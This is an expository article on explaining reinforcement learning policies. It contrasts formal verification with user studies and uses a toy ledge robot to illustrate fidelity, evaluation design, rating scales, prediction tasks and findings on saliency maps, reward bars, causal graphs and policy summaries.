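# Explaining reinforcement learning policies: user studies and formal methods

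## Reinforcement learning policies and two standards for explaining them

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer system, called an agent, to act through trial and error rather than from a list of correct actions. The agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward) based on the results, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Training produces a policy, the rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, lists Go, chess, shogi, Atari games and poker among the games in which RL agents have beaten people, and describes systems that nobody can interpret as unacceptable in fields including healthcare and autonomous driving. Most current policies are neural networks, and people cannot tell the reason for an action by reading a network's weights. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is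 research that aims to make policies and their individual decisions understandable to people.

Researchers hold explanations of reinforcement learning policies to two standards. Some show an explanation to people and measure what they then believe, predict or do. Others use logic or exhaustive computation to derive explanations that provably hold for every case in a stated model. Both groups start from the same mathematical description of an agent and its surroundings.

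### The decision process and a robot near a ledge

That description is the Markov decision process (MDP). Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states the world can be in and $A$ is the set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $R$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action, not on past states (Puiutta and Veith, 2020, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

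In a toy example, a robot's distance d from a ledge is measured in cells and starts at 4. The action "slow" moves the robot one cell towards the ledge and "fast" moves it two, but with probability 0.1 it slides one cell further than intended. The run ends when the robot docks at d = 1, earning a reward of 1, or falls at d = 0 or below, earning 0. The transition function $T$ fits in a small table.

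| Distance | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| d = 4 | d = 3 (0.9) or d = 2 (0.1) | d = 2 (0.9) or dock (0.1) |
| d = 3 | d = 2 (0.9) or dock (0.1) | dock (0.9) or fall (0.1) |
| d = 2 | dock (0.9) or fall (0.1) | fall (1.0) |

The robot also observes whether it is carrying a load, so a full state consists of the distance d and whether the robot is loaded. The load doesn't affect how the robot moves and slides, or which action the trained policy selects. Under that policy, the robot goes fast at d = 4 and slow at d = 3 and d = 2. The policy is deterministic, meaning it assigns one action to each state, whereas a stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action in a state.

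The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted more: $G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$ The goal of RL is to find a policy whose expected return is as high as possible. One of several reasons Bekkemoen gives for discounting is mathematical convenience, since the sum stays finite when $\gamma$ is below 1, even if the run never ends. The ledge robot doesn't need discounting ($\gamma = 1$), because every move brings it at least one cell closer and no run lasts more than three moves. Its return is therefore 1 if it docks and 0 if it falls, so its expected return is its probability of docking.

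The value function $Q$ applies the same idea to a single decision. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G \mid \text{start in } s,\ \text{take } a,\ \text{then follow } \pi\,\right],$$

the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ once in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on. For the robot, $Q^{\pi}(4, \text{slow})$ is the chance of docking if it goes slow from d = 4, against its usual policy, and then reverts to that policy. Many algorithms learn an estimate of $Q$ and take whichever action scores highest.

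Once a policy chooses the actions in an MDP, the result is an induced Markov chain, in which only chance determines the next state. For a deterministic policy, the chain's transition probabilities are $P(s,s') = T(s,\pi(s),s')$; for a stochastic one, they are the average of $T$ over the actions, weighted by the probability that the policy takes each. Under the trained policy, the robot goes from d = 4 to d = 2 or straight to the dock, and from d = 2 it docks or falls. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking* (2022) defines a state as reachable by a policy if it is reachable in the chain which that policy induces, so d = 3 is unreachable from the usual start. The policy still contains an action for d = 3, but someone who only watches the robot can't find out which action it is.

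### Why a neural policy is hard to read

The robot's policy fits on one line, but realistic state spaces are continuous or too large for a table of states and actions, so RL methods approximate the policy or the $Q$ function with a neural network. Qing and colleagues note that tracing a single parameter through such a network and extending the explanation to the whole network is intractable. Experts also cannot tell which input features the network relies on.

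Image classifiers have this problem too. RL adds two more, both of which follow from Bekkemoen's contrast between RL and supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. A supervised model gets immediate feedback on each prediction, but an RL agent may get its reward long after the decision that earned it, so the reasons for an action often lie in states the agent has not reached yet. The robot gets no reward at d = 4 whichever action it takes, and the reason to go fast there depends entirely on what can happen at d = 3 and d = 2. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that most affect the chosen action, could correctly pick out the distance sensor without showing a viewer why "fast" is better than "slow".

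Supervised learning also assumes that its examples are independent, but an agent's observations are not, because each action helps determine what the agent observes next. If the robot went slow at d = 4 instead of fast, it would reach d = 3 in nine runs out of ten instead of never. Changing one entry in a policy can thus make another entry matter that nobody had reason to inspect. An explanation built from recorded runs may also cover little beyond the states in those runs. Milani and colleagues note that surrogate policies (simpler models, such as decision trees, that imitate a neural policy) learn from the states the original policy visited and may not be robust in new ones.

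Relatively little research addresses the sequential part of the problem. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which is later and larger than the survey of the same name by Milani and colleagues, sorts the literature by what each method explains. It counts 176 works on whole policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences of interaction between agent and environment. Saulières attributes the imbalance to the influence of research on classifiers, which explains either a single decision or the whole model.

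### True, understood, useful

An explanation of a policy may be true of the policy, the person who receives it may understand it, and it may help that person do something. None of these guarantees another, and much confusion in the literature comes from testing one and claiming another.

The truth of an explanation is usually called its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the policy does. For a surrogate, Qing and colleagues express fidelity as a distance between the original policy and the surrogate. Any such measurement depends on which states it covers. Suppose a surrogate for the ledge robot goes fast at d = 4, fast at d = 3 and slow at d = 2. It agrees with the trained policy throughout actual runs but at only two of the three distances, because the two policies differ at d = 3, which those runs never reach. Both measurements are correct, but the difference matters if somebody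 places the robot at d = 3.

An explanation can also match a policy's behaviour without matching its computation. Some methods convert a recurrent network, one with an internal memory, into a small finite-state machine. Milani and colleagues point out that the agent then acts as if it were following the machine, though internally it is doing something else. Research on language models often uses a stricter standard called faithfulness, which requires an explanation to reflect the model's actual reasoning process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the process is not directly observable and the available proxies rest on different assumptions. A proof about which actions a policy takes can settle whether an explanation matches the policy's behaviour, but not whether it matches the underlying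 computation.

Whether an explanation produces understanding depends on the person receiving it. Puiutta and Veith want explanations that people without expertise can follow well enough to predict what the model will do. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) states that a faithful explanation may be hard to follow and a plausible one may not be faithful, so people can feel that they understand even when the explanation is false. XRL has examples of both problems. According to *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), earlier researchers tried giving people an agent's numerical rewards and costs directly. These numbers were accurate, but for complex policies they proved too overwhelming to help.

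The opposite failure, a convincing but false explanation, is more worrying. Some systems learn to explain an agent's actions from explanations that people wrote, and then produce fluent reasons like those a person would give. Milani and colleagues warn that such rationalisations can increase trust without reflecting how the agent decides. "The robot slowed down because it is carrying a load" would satisfy most visitors who saw a loaded robot slow down at d = 2, but it is false because the robot also slows down there without a load. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) address the difficulty of ensuring that textual explanations are correct as well as easy to understand. They have a language model write the explanation and then convert it into explicit rules, which they can evaluate quantitatively.

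An explanation's usefulness depends on the task. A supervisor who has learned the rule "fast at four, slow below" can predict every move the robot makes, but she still cannot decide whether to let it work above a walkway, because the rule doesn't include how often the robot falls. Her own opinion of the explanation is not a reliable guide to its usefulness either. Milani and colleagues criticize some user studies for testing only whether people believe an explanation is useful, without checking whether it is.

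*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language processing, argues that people's responses cannot show whether an explanation is true to the model. People who could judge whether an interpretation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the interpretation, so their ratings measure plausibility. The paper rejects users' task performance as evidence for a similar reason. The argument seems right about ratings, but prediction tests are a partial exception in RL, because the experimenter can compare each answer with what the agent does. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes tasks of this kind, such as predicting an agent's next action or its goal. If people who see an explanation consistently answer correctly on unfamiliar states, and people without it do worse, that is some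 evidence that the explanation contained true information. Wrong answers are ambiguous, since the explanation may have been false or the reader may have misread a true one.

### Three levels of evaluation

The standard scheme for grading such tests comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argue that some systems, such as postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation, because mistakes are harmless in some applications and long study and practical validation have earned trust in others. Explanation becomes necessary when the formal statement of the problem is incomplete. They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty, which people can quantify and reason about. The robot's 0.1 chance of sliding is uncertainty, and it is in the model. If the floor is sometimes wet and nobody put that in the model,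 the model is incomplete, and no calculation inside it will reveal the omission.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's most demanding level is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do the real task. For example, an experimenter might ask the people who run a loading dock to decide when to stop the robot, and see whether the explanation improves their decisions. A simplified or partial version of the task is acceptable if the participants are still domain experts. Doshi-Velez and Kim also include a baseline, which is how much an explanation from another human would have helped.

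Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but simplifies the task, which allows lay participants, larger samples and lower costs. The experimenter can ask participants to pick the better of two explanations, predict the system's output for a given input, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. For the ledge robot, a prediction question would be "What does it do at d = 3?" and a question about changing the output would be "It went fast. What would have made it go slow?"

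Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher chooses a measurable stand-in for intelligibility, such as the size of a decision tree, and shows that a method does well on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when someone has already validated the stand-in with people, though they also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. A small tree is evidence of a comprehensible policy only if people understand small trees of that kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim want each level of evaluation to inform the others. Real tasks should determine which simplified tasks are worth running, and performance on stand-ins should reflect performance in real settings.

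The scheme grades evidence about intelligibility and usefulness, so fidelity has to be tested separately. A dock's owners could work better with a slightly false explanation than with an exact one, and that would count as a success in an application-grounded study.

### What each tradition can settle

Formal methods are strongest on truth. In model checking, a computer exhaustively checks whether a model satisfies a precise requirement, or calculates the probability that it does. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) applies this to a trained policy together with its MDP. Related methods produce shields, components that block actions whose risk is too high. These results cover every state in the model, including d = 3, which an observer of the robot would never see. However, they depend on the model being accurate. If the model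 assumes that the robot slides one time in ten, but on the real floor it slides three times in ten, the theorem is still true of the model but doesn't describe the real floor.

User studies are needed to answer questions about people, because a proof cannot show how a dock supervisor will understand a formula. But these studies sample only some people and some situations, so a high average score is possible even if every participant would be wrong about a state the study did not test.

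A researcher can collect both kinds of evidence for the same explanation, since they bear on different questions. For example, "fast at four, slow at three or two, whatever the load" covers six cases, from three distances and two load conditions, and checking all six proves the sentence true of the policy. The researcher can then give the sentence to one group of participants, withhold it from another, and compare how well they predict the robot. If the first group does no better, the sentence has failed as an explanation even though it is true. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) similarly argues for complementing user-centred criteria with objective measures that work across domains and user groups.

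Few methods meet even one of these two standards. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of a representative sample of 49 published papers on single agents (24 per cent). Saulières, whose selection runs to 2024, found them in 55 of 238 (23 per cent). The two selections overlap and follow different rules, so they are poor evidence of a trend, but they give no sign that user studies have become more common. Both percentages also overstate how often researchers tested understanding, because they include studies that only asked participants whether they liked an explanation.

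The other three quarters do not necessarily come with proofs. Qing and colleagues observe that many XRL papers support their claim to explainability by showing and describing an example, which they call an informal metric. Their table of agents with interpretable policies or value functions has about twenty entries, and nearly all rely on such descriptions and the reward the agent earned. One entry includes a test of whether users could predict the agent, and another includes a measurement of fidelity.

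## How a user study tests an explanation

A score from a user study means little unless the reader knows who took part, what they had to do and what the comparison group saw.

### Designing the study

Researchers first have to decide what the explanation is for. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Balint Gyevnar and Mark Towers distinguish debugging, where developers check an agent before release or investigate a fault afterwards, from teaming, where people work alongside it. An explanation built for finding faults may help a researcher but not help an end user decide how far to trust the agent. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, match audiences to the stages of a project. RL experts need explanations during development, domain experts need a summary of learned behaviour when they decide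 whether the agent is ready, and end users need short explanations that don't distract them from their work. A developer of the ledge robot may want to know what it does at d = 3, while the dock supervisor wants to know whether to let it run today.

Recruitment should follow from that choice, because an explanation can work for some people and not for others. *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues), the report of a September 2024 seminar, includes Claudia Goldman's summary of an online study in which over 800 people experienced simulated automated driving with notifications about the car's behaviour. Age, gender and experience with driver-assistance systems could affect the results. The significant gains she reports in understanding and trust were for users over 60 with a non-negative prior attitude to trust and experience of automated driving features,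 so a study of students might have missed them.

The sample also has to be large enough to detect the explanation's effect. Suppose 60 per cent of people without an explanation can say what the ledge robot does at d = 3, and 75 per cent of people with one can. By the standard formula, a researcher needs about 150 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

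Participants then learn the task, and the researcher checks that they understood it. For the robot, she could ask how far "fast" moves it and what counts as a fall. This check should cover only the task and come before anyone sees an explanation. If she excludes people who misread the explanation, only the explanation group loses its weaker members, which raises its average even if the explanation doesn't help. Many studies add a training phase. In *RACCER* (2023), a paper on counterfactual explanations (altered states in which the agent would have acted differently), participants saw ten states for each agent before predicting its actions.

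Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a "no explanation" condition in every study, to find out whether people are guessing or favour certain answers. This condition can also show whether an explanation does harm. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) compared its own counterfactuals with those from an older method and with the original game states alone. The hypothesis was that the older method would do worse than no counterfactuals, because its altered states often failed to produce the action they were meant to illustrate. The user study in *RACCER* compared two counterfactual methods only with each other, so it can show which works better but not whether either one helps.

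In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one kind of explanation. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several, which requires fewer people because differences in ability between participants cancel out. But someone who has read that the robot goes slow at d = 3 still knows it in a later "no explanation" round, so the researcher needs a different robot for each round and has to vary the order of the rounds.

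Baier and colleagues suggest that the field adopt pre-registration, the practice in psychology of recording hypotheses and methods before running an experiment. This makes it harder to try several measures and report only the one that showed an effect. Most analyses produce a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the explanation had no effect. A high p-value doesn't establish that two things are equal, although researchers often read it that way. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), participants rated how true to the game generated and real images looked, on a six-point scale. Generated images averaged 4.00 and real ones 4.97. The difference was not significant (p = 0.458), but people may still have been able to tell the two kinds apart.

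### What ratings can establish

The easiest measure is to ask participants what they think. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues devised questionnaires for this in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). According to Gyevnar and Towers, these are the recommendations XRL researchers follow most, often without grounding in survey design. The satisfaction scale measures how well users feel they understand a system. The version in *Features of Explainability* (2022) asks participants to rate eight statements, which cover whether the explanation makes the system understandable, is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete, tells the user how to use the system, serves the user's goals, shows how accurate the system is, and lets the user judge when to trust it.

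The original evidence for the scale is modest. Hoffman and colleagues had 35 practitioners at a research meeting judge whether each draft item was essential, useful or unnecessary. Average agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 across professional groups, where the recommended minimum is 0.50. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a scale's items vary together, was a good 0.86. They then tested whether the scale separates good explanations from bad ones by asking eight volunteers to rate explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations scored higher, with a large effect but only marginal significance (p < 0.08). The reported test statistic, F = 0.455, is too small for that p-value and is probably a misprint for 4.55, which would fit.

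The main problem with that experiment is the choice of bad explanations, not the sample size. They were sparse and contained irrelevant details as well as some incorrect statements, so a volunteer could mark them down without noticing any error. The result doesn't show that people would give a low score to a fluent, detailed explanation that is false.

The trust scale has eight statements too. Participants rate their confidence in the system, its predictability, its reliability, its safety and its speed, whether it outperforms a novice, and whether they like using it. The remaining statement, about being wary of the system, is scored in reverse. One statement is that the user can count on the system "to be correct all the time". Anyone who agrees with that about the ledge robot is wrong, because the robot reaches d = 2 with probability 0.9 and then slides off with probability 0.1, so it falls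 in 9 runs out of 100. A higher trust score can therefore mean that an explanation has made users' judgment of the system worse. Hoffman and colleagues want trust to be appropriate, not just high, and recommend measuring it repeatedly during a study, since a single surprising error can destroy it. Scores are also hard to compare across studies. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), for instance, used Hoffman's satisfaction scale but a different trust scale.

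Ratings can show that people like an explanation, which matters if they are free to ignore it. They are more informative alongside a measure of performance, because an explanation can raise people's confidence without helping them do the task. In *ACTER* (2024), participants reported significantly more confidence after seeing the method's explanations, but counterfactuals did not help non-experts diagnose and correct failures any better.

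### What people do with an explanation

Gyevnar and Towers propose measuring behaviour instead, and illustrate their measures with a small grid game in which soldiers protect farmers from skeletons. The simplest measure, which most studies could use, is whether participants can predict the agent's next action. A researcher only has to sample states and look up the policy's action in each. The measure works less well when an agent has many possible actions, and predicting one step may reveal little about a task that takes thousands of steps.

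The ledge robot has two actions, so a participant who guesses at random scores 50 per cent on average. One who always answers "slow" scores 67 per cent if the questions cover all three distances, with and without a load, because "slow" is right in four of the six cases. If the questions come from recorded runs, they cover only d = 4 and d = 2, and a participant who has been told "it slows near the ledge" may get a perfect score without knowing anything about the risk of a fall.

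An explanation can also state the action that participants are asked to predict. "It will go slow because fast would take it over the ledge" is useful to a supervisor, but after reading it she needs no understanding to predict "slow". Gyevnar and Towers accept that the measure rules out explanations that include the next action, even though some users need that information. They suggest giving the comparison group a plain description of the next action, without reasons, as a control.

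Goal prediction tests whether participants understand the agent's whole task rather than just its next step. Researchers train several policies on different reward functions, and participants watch one and pick its goal from a list. This measure favours explanations of overall strategy and still works when the environment varies, but the explanation can't state the goal in full, and every extra goal means training another agent. Policies trained on different rewards may also behave the same way. Suppose a second ledge robot also earns 1 for docking but loses 0.05 for each move. Its best policy is to go fast at d = 3 as well as at d = 4, but neither robot ever reaches d = 3 from the usual start, so nobody can tell "dock" from "dock quickly" by watching them. If two of four listed goals are things no designer would want, participants can rule them out without reading the explanation.

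For long tasks, Gyevnar and Towers add sub-goal prediction, such as predicting whether the soldier is heading for the nearest bridge or attacking the skeleton in front of it. Explanations can then mention the next action or the final goal without giving away the answer. But they know of no objective way to find an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers may have to label states by hand. A participant may then score well simply by interpreting behaviour as the labeller did. The ledge robot's policy contains only an action for each state and no sub-goal, though an observer could reasonably say that the robot is "trying to get to two cells".

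In another task, participants find a change to the state that would make the agent act differently. They choose from a list of altered states or edit the state themselves. For the robot at d = 4, they might have to say whether loading it or moving it one cell closer would make it go slow. Anyone who believes that the robot slows down because of its load will get this wrong, even if they predicted every action in the recorded runs. The task suits decision trees because participants can follow the altered state through the tree. It is a poor test of counterfactual explanations, which often contain the answer. In a large state space, finding the smallest change that counts as correct can take a lot of computation.

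Researchers can record how long participants take to answer alongside any of these measures. Shorter times suggest that an explanation is easy to absorb, but they are noisy, and participants who give up also answer quickly. Time is most useful when combined with accuracy, for example to see whether wrong answers take longer than right ones.

In teaming, the obvious measure is how well the team does. Gyevnar and Towers cite an experiment that scored people on chess puzzles they solved with the help of an agent's explanations. Team performance is closer to what users want than any prediction score, but a strong agent or a skilled person can do well without explanations, so only the difference from a control group shows whether the explanations helped. A researcher can also count conflicts between teammates, such as blocking each other's path, attempting the same job or failing to communicate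 accurately. Conflict is a problem for people who work with robots, but it is difficult to measure, and a low count may only mean that the teammates stay out of each other's way. In the grid game, a soldier and a farmer who always stand side by side might have no conflicts even if the farmer never farms.

A high score on any of these tasks doesn't show why a participant answered correctly. Hoffman and colleagues cite research on a simulated industrial process that operators ran well even though their understanding of it was limited or even wrong. They recommend asking participants for a confidence rating and a reason with each prediction, and using more than one method to find out what participants believe. Analysing open-ended answers is slow, but 10 to 12 representative participants may be enough for that part of the study.

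### Decisions, and the form of the explanation

The ledge supervisor's real job is to decide when to stop the robot. *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* (Moll and Dorsch, 2025), which covers literature from 2017 to 2025, finds that evaluations rarely measure whether explanations improve people's decisions. The review organises the field with a framework from supervised learning, based on reasons, confidence and counterfactuals. It also treats task complexity and the format of the explanation as human factors that need attention in their own right.

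Their review also separates constructive methods, which produce an explicit explanation, from supportive ones, which offer visual or textual cues and leave users to infer the agent's reasoning. "It went slow because fast would take it over the ledge" is a constructive explanation, and a display that highlights the distance reading is a supportive one. The distinction affects how to interpret a study's results, because users may fail with a supportive explanation by drawing the wrong inference from the right cue, and success with a constructive explanation may only show that they can repeat it.

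### Must researchers test explanations on people?

The case for user studies is an argument with four premises.

1. An explanation of a policy is meant to help somebody understand the policy or act on it.
2. Whether it helps depends on what that person already knows and wants to do, so nobody can settle the matter from the explanation's length, wording or fidelity.
3. Neither the researcher's intuition nor the user's own feeling of understanding is a reliable substitute for observation.
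4. A controlled study can observe whether the explanation helps.

So anyone who claims an explanation helps people should test it on people. Hoffman and colleagues support the view that explanations depend on the user, describing explanation as an interaction rather than a property of statements. They also cite evidence that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems. But *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a review of 73 papers, reports no consensus among researchers on whether user evaluation is crucial, or on what to evaluate and how.

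High cost is a reason not to run a user study, but it does not entitle a researcher to claim what the study would have shown. Baier and colleagues acknowledge that human participants add cost and difficulty, and they list two alternatives: evaluating with existing human data or models of human behaviour, and studying objective properties such as a method's speed. These are sensible ways to discard bad methods early.

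A more serious objection is that studies use lay participants and toy games. If an explanation's value depends on who receives it and why, as the argument assumes, then a result from volunteers playing a grid game may not carry over to a dock supervisor, though there is no better evidence that an untested explanation would help one. Gyevnar and Towers regard toy environments as a necessary first step and want the field to move to more realistic ones. Until it does, researchers should limit their claims to the people and task they studied.

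Critics also point out, correctly, that a study can't show that an explanation is true. The argument is only that a study can show whether an explanation helps. A false explanation can even get a perfect prediction score. If every question at d = 2 shows a loaded robot and every question at d = 4 shows an unloaded one, "it slows down when it is carrying a load" gives the right answer every time. A question about an unloaded robot at d = 2 would reveal the mistake, but only if the researcher thought to include it.

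## What user studies have found about explanations of agents

Some explanations display quantities from inside an agent's network, some describe the causes or consequences of an action, and some show the agent acting. In user studies so far, people have done best with well-chosen examples of behaviour, though most of the evidence comes from games. The explanations people liked were often not the ones that helped them.

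### Saliency maps and reward bars

One way to compute a saliency map is to change part of the state, run the network on the original and changed states, and subtract one output from the other. If the difference is large, that part appears bright on the map.

Reward decomposition requires a change to training. The designer sorts rewards into types, and the agent learns a separate value function $Q_c$ for each type $c$, so that

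$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a).$$

A viewer can then see each action as a set of bars, one for each type of reward. The second ledge robot, for example, earns 1 for docking and loses 0.05 for each move. At d = 3, it prefers "fast", worth 0.85 in total, to "slow", worth 0.815. The bars explain this preference, which the totals alone don't. "Fast" has 0.90 for docking and −0.05 for moves, while "slow" has 0.91 and −0.095, so going fast slightly raises the risk of a fall but saves time.

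Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested both kinds of explanation on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom were computer science students or had taken an AI course. They built a small strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four quadrants at each of 14 decision points. The agent had six types of reward, with a network for each. To compute saliency, the researchers changed whole objects instead of single pixels, for example by removing a tank or turning a friend into an enemy. One group of participants saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. Participants predicted each attack before seeing the agent's choice and any explanation of it. At the end they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against a rubric.

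Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Reward bars may still help on their own. The two groups that saw them, taken together, did significantly better than the two that didn't (p = 0.012), and the same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086). But each comparison includes the group that saw both explanations, so neither can isolate the effect of a single explanation.

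The bars may also have given participants some of the words that earned marks under the rubric. One of the rubric's basic concepts was that the agent maximises its score, and 36 of the 46 participants who mentioned this had seen the bars. The more impressive result is that all eight participants who noticed a fault in the agent's value estimates had seen the bars. The estimates included large penalties for damaging friendly units, even for actions that attacked enemies. They dated from training, when the agent sometimes attacked friends at random to explore. The trained agent appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no other option, so the fault was hard to see in its behaviour.

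Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. Accuracy varied widely between decision points and did not improve with practice. Of the 19 people who correctly predicted that the agent would attack an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a threatened friend, about 13 had seen reward bars. At three other decision points, the control group predicted best and the group with both explanations predicted worst. One control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. People with both explanations also made up 63 per cent of those who ran out of time.

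### Consequences and causes

Users often want to know why an agent did one thing and not another. Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, answer by simulating both courses of action. They turn the user's alternative into a value function $Q_I$ that favours the actions she asked about, and add it to the agent's own value function $Q_t$:

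$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a).$$

The effect of $Q_I$ fades with distance from the current state, so the resulting policy follows the user's suggestion for a while and then returns to the agent's usual behaviour. The method simulates both this policy and the original. It then translates the states and outcomes into terms such as "next to the monster" and reports the consequences that differ.

If chance affects the outcome, the method can follow the most probable transition at each step, but that can hide a risk. Suppose the dock supervisor asks why the original ledge robot goes fast at d = 4 instead of slow. The robot docks safely on the most probable path either way, so the explanation would include the extra move needed to go slow but leave out the falls, which end about 9 runs in 100 at either speed. Van der Waa and colleagues also suggest constructing a Markov chain, which would include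 the falls.

In a pilot study by van der Waa and colleagues, 82 participants saw pairs of example explanations for an agent crossing a small grid with traps and a monster, and chose the one they felt helped them more. They tended to prefer explanations of the whole strategy to explanations of single actions, and more information to less. The study measured only preference, and van der Waa and colleagues note that the best next action was usually obvious in such a simple grid, so explaining it may have seemed trivial.

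Causal models had a stronger test in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019), which represents a game as variables that influence one another, with actions attached to the links. Experts specify which variables are linked, and the system learns equations for the links while the agent trains. It can then answer "why not action B?" by comparing what the equations predict for B and for the action the agent chose. A between-subjects experiment with 120 participants compared these explanations with baselines, using agents trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II. Puiutta and Veith report that the causal explanations led to significantly better task prediction and higher satisfaction, but not to higher trust. A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds decision trees that represent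 the agent's policy, and draws on 240 explanations from a human-agent experiment.

In games with many units, some of these causal links are uninformative. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) gives the example of a link from attacking units to the enemy's base, which appears whenever those units destroy the base and adds little to what a viewer can already see in the game. It instead uses recorded play to learn links between strategic features. Experts choose these features, such as how many units of each type each side has. For every pair of features, a statistical model produces a range of estimates of how a higher value of one would change the other, with the remaining features held constant. The graph gets an arrow between the two if the middle 95 per cent of these estimates lies entirely above or entirely below zero. The method assumes that the chosen features include every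 relevant influence, and its graphs describe the agent's behaviour, not its network's computation.

Zhang and colleagues' user study had eight participants, all experienced players of strategy games. Each answered prediction questions with the causal graph and different ones without it. They got 8 out of 8 right with the graph and 4 out of 8 without it, when they could look at earlier states and at scores for the influence of each feature. These figures imply one scored answer per person in each condition, so four people did better with the graph and none did worse. If the graph made no difference, there would still be a one in eight chance that all four differences went the same way, whether for or against the graph. Zhang and colleagues rightly call the study exploratory. Some graphs may also have shown something close to the answer. In one question, participants had to predict how the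 blue side would respond to the red side's heavy units, and the options included building a barracks and then ranged units. One published graph has arrows from blue barracks to blue ranged units and from there to red heavy units.

The players rated the graphs for individual game states 4.00 to 4.75 out of 5 on average. One player was at first confused by two arrows, which indicated that blue heavy units reduced blue ranged units and vice versa, but accepted them as a trade-off after the experimenter explained. Both arrows disappear from the graph for the whole game when Zhang and colleagues use a 99 per cent interval instead of a 95 per cent one, so the experimenter may have persuaded the player of a relationship that the data support only weakly.

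### Selected moments of play

People can also learn about an agent by watching it, but full recordings are long and often uneventful. HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, selects the moments when a wrong action would cost the most. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which uses it as a baseline, gives the importance of a state as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

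During simulated runs, the algorithm builds a summary of the most important states it has met so far, along with the moves before and after each one. When it meets a more important state, that state replaces the least important one in the summary. Amir and Amir also introduced a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary so that the summary doesn't fill up with near-identical scenes.

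For the original ledge robot, importance is 0.9 at d = 2, where going fast guarantees a fall, and only 0.001 at d = 4. A summary would therefore select the slow move at d = 2, and only the surrounding moves would show viewers that the robot ever goes fast. The formula also can't distinguish a state where one of nine actions is fatal from a state where eight are, if the rest are good. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the gap between the best and second-best actions, for Pacman agents with nine possible actions.

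In the original user study of HIGHLIGHTS, participants watched summaries of three Pacman agents that had trained for different lengths of time. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that participants assessed the agents' relative performance more accurately when clips were selected using the importance measure than when they were selected in other ways. The paper also notes that such studies focused mainly on how skilled agents appeared to be. Viewers can judge which agent is more skilled without being able to predict what any of them will do next.

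Agents with different priorities make a harder test, because it is unclear which one is more skilled. In *GANterfactual-RL*, a Pacman agent that hunted ghosts averaged 2,036 points and survived for 708 steps, while one that avoided ghosts averaged 944 points and survived for 6,490. An agent's priorities can't be inferred from its reward values either. In the study by Septon and colleagues, an agent received a reward of 1 for a normal pill and 5 for a power pill, but it concentrated on normal pills when no special weighting was applied.

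### Identifying an agent's goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation on the same people and the same task. The researchers trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different rewards. The first earned points for eating dots, the second for eating energy pills and the ghosts that those pills make edible, and the third for every step it survived. The fourth lost points for every step it survived, which rewarded dying quickly. The researchers included this goal because developers looking for faults need to recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a person.

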